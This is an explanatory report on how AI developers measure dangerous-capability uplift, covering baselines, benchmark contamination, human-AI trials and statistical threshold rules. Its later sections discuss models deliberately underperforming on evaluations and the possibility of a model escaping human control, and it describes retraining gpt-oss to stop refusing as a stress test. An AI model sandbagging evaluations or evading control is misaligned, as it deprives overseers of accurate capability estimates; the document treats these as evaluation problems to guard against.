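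Leaked answers usually distort the result the other way. If a test has been online for a year, the newer model is more likely to have been trained on its questions, so part of its gain may come from memorization. The Forum listed SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, among the common benchmarks in April 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI had concluded that a widely used version of it, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI. Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

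OpenAI built a new troubleshooting test for gpt-oss covering 52 laboratory procedures. Specialists with doctorates wrote up the procedures, which they had used themselves and which nobody could find online. Models that can browse the web can look up answers, so for the hacking challenges Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with published solutions and any page containing the correct answer.

A test can also be too easy or too hard to separate the models. If two models score 97% and 98%, the second may be far more capable than the first, because the test has almost no questions left that could show a larger gap. In the gpt-oss study, every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it had hints. The zeros were good evidence that all the models lacked important skills, but they didn't show which model was closest to gaining them.

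New kinds of ability should be tested separately because existing tests may not measure them. A model might score two points lower than its predecessor on written biology questions, yet be the first that can identify mistakes in a video of someone's laboratory work. The Forum advises developers to ask specialists whether such an ability changes what an attacker could do. An ability that could help with laboratory work may justify thorough testing even if the model's general scores are below the frontier. Basic computer use or a longer context window may not justify it if attackers could already achieve as much by other means.

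### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models

OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss knowing that it couldn't withdraw the models later. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether attackers could train the larger model up to the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cybersecurity. The second is whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

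Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology with a web browser and, separately, on 264 hacking challenges. They compared it mainly with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its High capability threshold.

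| Models compared | Tests | Result for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest |
| Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Four biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average |
| Retrained gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 with browsing | The same four tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Hacking challenges and simulated networks | No better on any test |
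| Released gpt-oss and other open models, without browsing | OpenAI's biology tests | Another model at or near its score on most tests |

The researchers did not retrain the rival open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), so some of the retrained model's lead may come from its extra training. This bias made the comparison more cautious for this decision, because it exaggerated what gpt-oss would add. If a rival still scored higher, it was probably the more capable model. The comparison in the last row is fairer, since none of its models had special training for the study.

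The troubleshooting test was an important exception, because gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on it even before retraining. The questions were new, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the lead. gpt-oss may therefore have been a real advance over those models in working out why an experiment failed. The EU rule covers every relevant benchmark, so a lead like this would probably have stopped OpenAI from calling gpt-oss similarly safe to them under that rule.

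The comparison with o3 was also close to a threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun to treat its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. But OpenAI also had evidence besides the comparison, because even after retraining, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small but called their results noisy. They also urged developers to consider absolute risk, so that risk doesn't creep up over a series of open releases.

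### A government test of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Anthropic models under equal conditions in the spring of 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack three times. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model and the next best, averaged 16 steps.

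Because the token budgets matched, AISI could attribute the six-step gap to the model rather than to the test conditions. But two older models on its chart, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, had only 10 million tokens each, and models generally got further with more. A fair comparison with them would use Mythos Preview's progress at 10 million tokens.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much better it was, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had failed to complete. A model can evidently change under the same name, so evaluators who use an earlier model as a baseline should record the exact version they tested.

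With a gap this large, evaluators can't rely on the old assessment, but the gap doesn't establish how dangerous the new model is. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI plans to add defences to its simulations, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

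### Using an unexpected jump as a trigger

The pace of progress affects how long a developer can rely on an old evaluation. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten its projections. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. A developer that had planned a full assessment every twelve months based on the old estimate would now see roughly twice as much growth between assessments.

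A broad index can give an earlier warning. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch found that the score was above the earlier trend. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is roughly four months of progress at that rate.

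A developer could require a full assessment of any model that scores five points above the last one it assessed in full. Fable 5.2's five-point jump is over a different company's record, so it doesn't show how far the model is from the last one Anthropic assessed in full. Comparing each model only with the latest release would be worse still, because a run of two-point gains would never trigger a full assessment.

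An above-trend score on the index is a good reason for developers to start a deeper evaluation, but it is weak evidence of any particular danger. Because the index is an average, it can also hide a sharp improvement in one area, such as virology, when a model's other scores barely move. Developers should therefore still test the dangerous areas directly when the score is ordinary.

### When nobody tested the reference

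US medical device regulation shows how a chain of comparisons can start from a product the regulator never reviewed. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can sell many kinds of device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Devices sold before the law took effect could serve as predicates although the FDA had never reviewed them, and each newly cleared device could then become the predicate for another.

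The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip, this way in 2005, without a clinical trial. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after patient registry data showed that about 13% of recipients needed another operation within five years.

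A clearance can also stay in force after the device it relied on is recalled. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh support for the bladder, in 1999. A rival sling that the FDA had cleared in 1998 with ProteGen as a predicate stayed on the market.

It is harder to establish how often the system fails. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen counted 113 recalls for the most serious hazards between 2005 and 2009 (*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, 2011). Eighty involved devices cleared by comparison, and 21 involved devices that had gone through full FDA approval. But far more devices are cleared by comparison, so these counts don't show that such devices are more likely to fail. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, examined recalls from the same years and found that less than 0.5% of clearances had led to a recall for the most serious hazards.

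That is the main defence of the system, along with speed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA took an average of 20 hours to review a comparison and 1,200 hours to review a full application. Requiring a clinical trial for every new thermometer would make little sense. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, nevertheless recommended replacing the system. It argued that a comparison with an untested device can't establish safety, but stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA kept the system, but in 2016 it began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

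The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a similar loophole, since a model released before July 2025 can be a reference without a full assessment. The Code limits the damage better than the American law did, because a company can't keep relying on a reference model that no longer qualifies as safe. The loophole should also matter less each year, because few new frontier models will score as low as models from early 2025, and companies will mostly be able to use it for smaller, weaker models.

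The analogy with medical devices has limits. A faulty hip implant harms the people who receive it, and a registry can reveal the problem while most patients are still well. AI models, unlike implants, have attackers looking for ways to misuse them, and a single success could be catastrophic. However, a developer that discovers it never properly tested its reference model can usually still test it, whereas surgeons can't give patients a hip implant from the 1960s to compare it with a new one.

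## Measuring people working with AI

Developers usually compare a new model with an earlier one by testing both without a human user. Most of the misuse that safety frameworks cover involves a person, who has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and do whatever the model can't. That person may make up for the model's weaknesses or fail to use its strengths, so evaluators can't predict how well the two will do together from how well each does alone.

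*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI system's answer before giving their own. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. Those people did better than they would have without the AI, but worse than if they had copied its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

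Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Against that same baseline, the combination typically did better when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. It also did worse on tasks with a fixed set of options. It may have done better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but that estimate came from only 34 results and wasn't clearly above zero.

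Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The meta-analysis also covers only tasks that the person and the AI could each do alone, which excludes laboratory work because a chatbot can't physically do it. Still, models now outscore experts on many written tests of dangerous knowledge, and when the AI was better than the person in these experiments, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. Evaluators who test only the pair may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by following the model's advice more closely. If they test only the model, they may assume attackers can use knowledge that few of them could apply.

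### The groups an uplift study needs

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend that every study of harmful uplift include at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. To measure the human-AI baseline, evaluators need another group of people who work with earlier models.

Suppose evaluators run all four conditions on a difficult task, with these invented results:

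| Condition | Success rate | What evaluators learn |
|---|---|---|
| People with the internet only | 20% | What people can do without AI |
| People with the earlier model | 40% | What people can already do with AI |
| People with the new model | 50% | What people could do after the release |
| The new model alone | 60% | How much people lose by not following the model |

The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over the internet and 10 points over the earlier model. The 30-point figure measures how much AI has added in total, so it is the one to compare with a threshold that refers to ordinary tools. The 10-point figure measures the difference the release would make if everyone could already use the earlier model. If only a few approved companies could use that model, the relevant comparison for everyone else is still 50% with the new model against 20% with the internet.

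Detecting the smaller difference takes many more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%, evaluators need about 39 people in each group, compared with about 390 for a rise from 40% to 50%. A developer with 40 people per group can therefore expect to detect the uplift over the internet but will probably miss the uplift over the earlier model.

The choice of earlier model also affects the measured improvement. In Anthropic's virology uplift trial for Claude Mythos Preview, people with the new model made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the results. The improvement is 2.3 mistakes over Opus 4.6 but only 1.3 over Opus 4.5, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the most recent predecessor is an attacker's best alternative. The simplest solution is to let the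 comparison group use any earlier models, and to let the new-model group use those as well, since a real attacker could combine them.

All the groups should also work at the same time, because both the models and people's skill with AI change. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom pointed out that people's familiarity with language models changes within six months.

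### Assignment, training, time and scoring

The most carefully controlled public example is a trial by Active Site, a research organisation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work that resembles producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The novices worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with no human guidance beyond safety training. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

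An independent statistician assigned people to the groups at random. If participants chose their own group, those who already used AI well might pick the AI group, and evaluators would mistake their skill for the model's effect. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, which evaluators can account for statistically.

Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in, so the training itself couldn't explain any difference between the groups. How much training is realistic depends on the threat model. One practitioner Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete newcomer to AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.

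Active Site allowed participants a generous 156 hours (39 four-hour sessions) and unlimited attempts at each task.

Two couriers collected the participants' samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before measuring them, so they didn't know whose work they were judging. Blind scoring is harder for written work, because AI can leave a recognisable style. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI wrote answers about 38 words longer and used many more step-by-step lists. A marker who noticed this pattern could guess which answers came from the AI group even with the names removed.

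Participants can always tell whether they are using a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is an extreme case. It includes a small randomised study of people reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without AI agents. People did better with agents, and the gain was statistically significant. But there were only five participants, who had all co-written the study and knew what it was meant to test. They published detailed logs of their work so that others could look for signs of bias.

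Researchers disagree about how much a study should aim for a single number. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to name the smallest effect that would worry them and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tested a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concluded that seeking statistical power made no sense for these studies and favored describing in detail how AI changes what people do.

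A developer that has to apply a numerical threshold needs numbers as well as description. If it knows only that 5% of people succeeded, it won't know what stopped the others or whether the next model is likely to remove the obstacle. Active Site collected both kinds of evidence by recording who finished and how far each participant got.

### Uplift as a ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard measure for these studies, the harmful capability uplift ratio:

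U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means the AI makes no difference. In the invented example, U is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5. The same calculation against the earlier model gives 1.25. A related measure, the synergy ratio, divides the pair's performance by that of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Here it is 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, so the pair does worse than the model alone.

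Ratios let evaluators compare studies that use different scales, such as accuracy in one and points for a written plan in another. But a ratio can hide the size of the danger. If AI raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000, U is 5. If it raises the rate from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, even though AI adds 1,000 times as many successes among the same number of people. A high success rate without AI also limits U. When 20% of people succeed without AI, U can't exceed 5 even if everyone succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 or more as an example of the smallest effect a study should be able to detect, but for a task with that 20% baseline, the study would be designed to detect an effect only if everyone succeeded with AI. Evaluators should report the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio.

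If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new capability, and say it calls for the closest scrutiny. But with a small control group, the lack of successes may be due to chance. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Evaluations of people working with AI have often used small groups. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public ones, mostly by AI companies. Four give no sample size, and none of those that compared separate groups had more than 25 people or teams per group.

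Since developers release models faster than anyone can run large trials, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from cheaper tests. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past trials to estimate how much uplift tends to rise with scores on certain benchmarks. A developer would enter its new model's scores and run a human trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but it needs many more good trials than exist now. The predictions would also become unreliable if people started using AI differently, for example by handing whole tasks to an agent rather than asking a chatbot for advice.

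### From small teams to large trials

The best-known early studies tested language models that are now several generations old. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published an experiment in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using language models from the summer of 2023. Specialists rated the plans for viability. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated a U of 0.94, meaning that teams with AI scored slightly lower. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.64 for the difference. OpenAI's 2024 study gave 100 people, in groups of 25, written research tasks related to biological threats. U was 1.15, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

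The main measure in Active Site's much larger trial was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

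The interval is wide because very few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4-fold (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

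Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices questions from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Assignment was fully random only for the 47 participants with technical backgrounds. The other ten alternated between working with AI and without it.

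On the virology troubleshooting test described earlier, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may make the novices look better than they are. On several of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices who used it, for example 49% compared with 25% in molecular biology. This fits the earlier meta-analysis, in which an AI that was better than people at a task tended to do worse when paired with them.

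Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, covered all four CBRN domains and had 527 participants with a little relevant education. One group wrote attack plans with a search engine, another wrote them with an unreleased model, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be at least a tenth of the scoring scale and statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. The model met this standard only in the radiological domain, and it no longer did when Amazon added safeguards and repeated the tests.

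Requiring both kinds of improvement makes a false alarm less likely, but a model that only helps an attacker write a better new plan still helps the attacker. Amazon also corrected strictly for the number of comparisons it made, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. Everyone who revised a plan had the model, so nobody knows how much people would have improved their plans just by rereading them the next day. Amazon could have measured this with a group that revised without the model.

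The same study illustrates why evaluators can't rely on the model's answers alone. In the chemical domain, specialists rated 69% of the model-assisted work they sampled as showing instruction at or above an expert's level, but people with the model didn't produce materially better chemical plans.

RAND ran a randomised trial in cybersecurity for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people of differing skill, half of them with AI, to complete three simulated attacks. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds.

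Much of the novices' gain came in the first few questions. The researchers think AI may have given beginners enough skill or confidence to keep going, rather than helping equally at every stage. Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI, but this result was not statistically significant either. It is hard to interpret because AI may have changed which novices finished as well as how quickly they worked.

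### Why written tests and laboratory work give different results

The studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site tested novices with largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. AI roughly tripled accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' study but made no clear difference to completion in Active Site's. Because the models were so similar, the choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed.

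A laboratory experiment succeeds only if every step does, which is one reason AI can raise scores on a written test by more than it raises success in the laboratory. Suppose an experiment involves two decisions that need knowledge and three steps that need manual skill. Novices get each decision right 50% of the time without AI and 80% with it, but succeed at each manual step 60% of the time either way. On a written test that asks for both decisions, AI raises the success rate from 25% to 64%. In the laboratory, where all five steps must go right, it raises the rate from about 5% to 14%. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the gain is 39 percentage points on the test and only about 8 in the laboratory. A trial with 75 people in each group would fail to detect the laboratory gain more than half the time.

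Active Site's estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement is lower than this arithmetic implies, so other factors probably contributed. Specialists write the questions in most biology tests, using the correct technical terms. But a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise when the model's answer makes no sense. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

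The models also made mistakes, often giving people who were assembling DNA incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. A mistake that would lose one mark on a written test can delay laboratory work by a week. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about as often.

The resources given to the control group also affect the comparison. In one task set by Zhang and colleagues, participants had to solve a virology design problem, and the researchers gave both groups the published paper that described the key method. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Finding that paper may have been most of what AI could contribute. The models' refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this task, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, evaluators should be careful about giving participants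 a resource that a real attacker would have to find.

Physical trials are more realistic in some ways, but Active Site's participants never had to acquire equipment or combine the tasks into one project. AI might help more with those steps than it did with the lab work, or people might fail at them with or without it. A developer that uses the trial to judge the whole path to a weapon is making untested assumptions about those steps.

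### How uplift studies mislead

The most serious problem is that large trials are slow. METR (2026), an account of lessons from the Active Site trial by one of the trial's senior authors, explains that a large trial takes many weeks, whereas a company usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Companies launched four new frontier models while Active Site was running. Its participants stopped work in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By June, Anthropic believed that its new Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Active Site studied novices rather than such attackers, but Anthropic's judgement still makes the trial's results a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

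A model can change during a study. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse far more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the average result may not be accurate for either. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. Active Site instead gave its AI group new models as they came out, which is closer to real life but means the result can't be attributed to any one model.

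Control groups may also use AI secretly. If a fifth of the internet group in the invented example used the new model, and succeeded as often as the people who were supposed to have it, the group's success rate would rise from 20% to 26%, and evaluators would measure an uplift of 24 points rather than 30. Researchers can provide locked-down laptops, block AI websites and let participants admit to cheating afterwards without losing their pay. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and its network. Four of its 76 control participants still reported occasionally using AI for study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

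Pay affects how hard people try as well as whether they cheat. Zhang and colleagues argue that most people doing their written tasks had little reason to break the rules, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. That also gave them little financial reason to do well. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Neither arrangement reproduces the motivation of someone determined to cause harm, who would probably get more out of both the internet and the model.

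Participants who don't know how to use AI well can make a model look harmless. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyze photographs of their cells or equipment. The evidence that more training would help is mixed. People who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and they may have needed to ask better questions rather than more questions.

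Refusals also lower the apparent uplift. In RAND's cyber trial, half the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Active Site reduced the problem by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests. Evaluators who also want to test the safeguards can add a group that uses the model with them on. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

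AI agents create a newer problem, because they need so little help that the person's skill hardly matters. Four weeks after RAND published its cyber trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results on the same challenges using Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself. The researchers used two models from the spring of 2026 and gave them simple instructions with no real hacking knowledge. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours, even with AI.

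The first study reasonably measured what people could do with the chatbots of 2025. A developer that used it in June 2026 to argue that novices gain little from AI would have been badly wrong about those same challenges. But the challenges had no active defenders, so the agent's success doesn't show that a novice could break into a well-protected company. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be helping defenders.

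Running the model alone is far cheaper than recruiting 157 people, so evaluators can repeat that part of a study with every release. When a new model working alone beats the best group of people from the last trial, the old estimate of uplift is out of date, and the developer shouldn't use it to argue that the risk is low. This check works well for hacking. For laboratory work, evaluators can repeat the written parts, but they still need people to test the bench work.

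METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR expects later trials to go faster, and considers skilled staff harder to find than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model, or a group that uses only earlier models, is fairly easy once a trial is under way. METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

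## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at 10 percentage points of uplift and runs an uplift trial with 75 people in each group. Six succeed with the internet alone and 12 succeed with the model, so the success rate rises from 8% to 16%. The developer could truthfully report that the 8-point gain is below the threshold and isn't statistically significant, but neither finding would show that the model is safe.

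### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

In groups this small, a few lucky participants can change the result considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +18 points. That range includes both zero and the 10-point threshold, so the trial hasn't shown that the model helps, but it also hasn't ruled out that the model is over the threshold. A developer that reports only "no significant difference" leaves out that the gain could be as large as 18 points.

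Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and it concluded that the pilot wasn't strong evidence either way. If there were four people in each group, even three successes with Claude and none without it would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.14).

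Raman and colleagues describe two rules for ruling out a threshold. The developer can compare the threshold with the average uplift or with the upper end of the confidence interval. In the invented trial, the model passes under the first rule because the average of 8 points is below the threshold of 10, but it fails under the second because the upper end of the interval is 18. If a model's true uplift were exactly 10 points, the first rule would clear it about half the time and the second about one time in 40. When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend more work with a larger sample.

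If about 10% of people succeed without the model and it truly adds nothing, the developer needs roughly 140 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain. If the model truly adds 5 points, the developer needs about 680 per group, because the study has to distinguish a 5-point gain from a 10-point one. The developer could have calculated before recruiting anyone that, with 75 people per group, even a model that adds nothing would pass the stricter test only about half the time.

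### Writing the rule before the tests

A developer should write its decision rule before it sees any results. For the invented trial, the rule might read:

- The threshold is 10 points more successes than people achieve with the tools of January 2021.
- The model is below it if the upper end of the 95% interval for the gain is under 10 points.
- The model has reached it if the lower end is over 10 points.
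- After any other result, the stronger safeguards apply while a larger trial runs.
- The previous model, and people using it, go through the same tests in the same weeks.
- The next full test is in six months, or earlier if a much better way of using the model appears.

The rule for unclear results matters most, because a model near the threshold will usually produce them. Without such a rule, staff have to argue about a borderline score when the release date is close. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes a rule that required the company to apply stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

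The developer also has to decide in advance how to score repeated attempts. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult questions about engineering harmless organisms. The model averaged 45%, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, so a developer that chose the scoring method after seeing the scores could move the result by 36 points. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. In hacking, an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so it makes sense to count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

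### Allowing for weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A confidence interval allows for chance, but not for testers who fail to bring out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

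Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish lower bounds on ability, not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do it, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers haven't found the right approach.

A developer can add an allowance to its estimate for gains from later tools. Suppose a model scores 45%, give or take 5 points, and the threshold is 60%. If later tools have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points, the upper end of the estimate is 65%, and the developer can't rule out that the model reaches the threshold. But the allowance is only a guess from past experience, and GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points. Trying harder to elicit the ability is better than relying on a larger allowance.

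Testers usually start by removing a model's safeguards, but this doesn't always produce the highest score. Anthropic found that the final versions of its Claude 4 models did better on a long virology task than versions without safeguards. It makes sense to test both and use the higher score.

A low score can also come from a faulty test. While SecureBio was testing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of biology questions fell below those of o3, an older model. SecureBio noticed the change, but the scores alone would have made the agent look less capable than o3.

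Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. Further training on correct answers may force a model to show what it can do, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this works only if people have those answers. Nobody can supply examples of a kind of security flaw that humans haven't discovered. If testers find signs that a model is holding back, they should treat the result as missing rather than low.

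Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers shouldn't rely on evaluations as their main assurance of safety. They are less pessimistic about misuse, because testers only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Testers can also use unprotected versions of the model and further training, which attackers lack. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it, and a government's specialists might outdo them even without that. If the model acts on its own, testers would also have to find abilities that no human attacker could elicit. So a good trial can support a limited claim, such as that beginners can't do much with a hosted model today. The same trial is much weaker evidence that a model couldn't escape human control, and a developer worried about that also needs containment and monitoring.

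### When the baselines disagree

Evaluators decide whether the model has reached the threshold by comparing it with the baseline named in that threshold. The other comparisons help them explain the result and plan the next tests.

If people using a new model clear the threshold but the model is no better than its predecessor, the predecessor is probably over the threshold too, and both need the stronger safeguards.

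A model that far outscores its predecessor but remains well below experts may not have reached an expert-level threshold, but the developer has less time than it thought before a model does. A small gain over the predecessor isn't very reassuring either, because a series of gradual changes can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. For this reason, Anthropic treated Opus 4's similarity to an earlier model on the questions about harmless organisms as only weak evidence.

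The hardest case is a model that beats experts on written tests but barely helps the people who use it. The developer then has to find out whether those users lack manual skill or face an obstacle that practice or an AI agent working alone could remove. Until the developer knows, it should act on the written test results, which are more worrying.

### Safety margins and the cost of false alarms

Raman and colleagues want developers to act before a model reaches a worrying level of capability. They suggest setting a threshold halfway between novice and human expert level, especially for open-weight models. Suppose novices score 10% on a test and experts score 50%, which puts the threshold at 30%. A model that scores 35% has passed the threshold but is still well below expert level. If attackers could add 15 points by training it further, it would match the experts. The margin gives the developer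 time to act before that happens.

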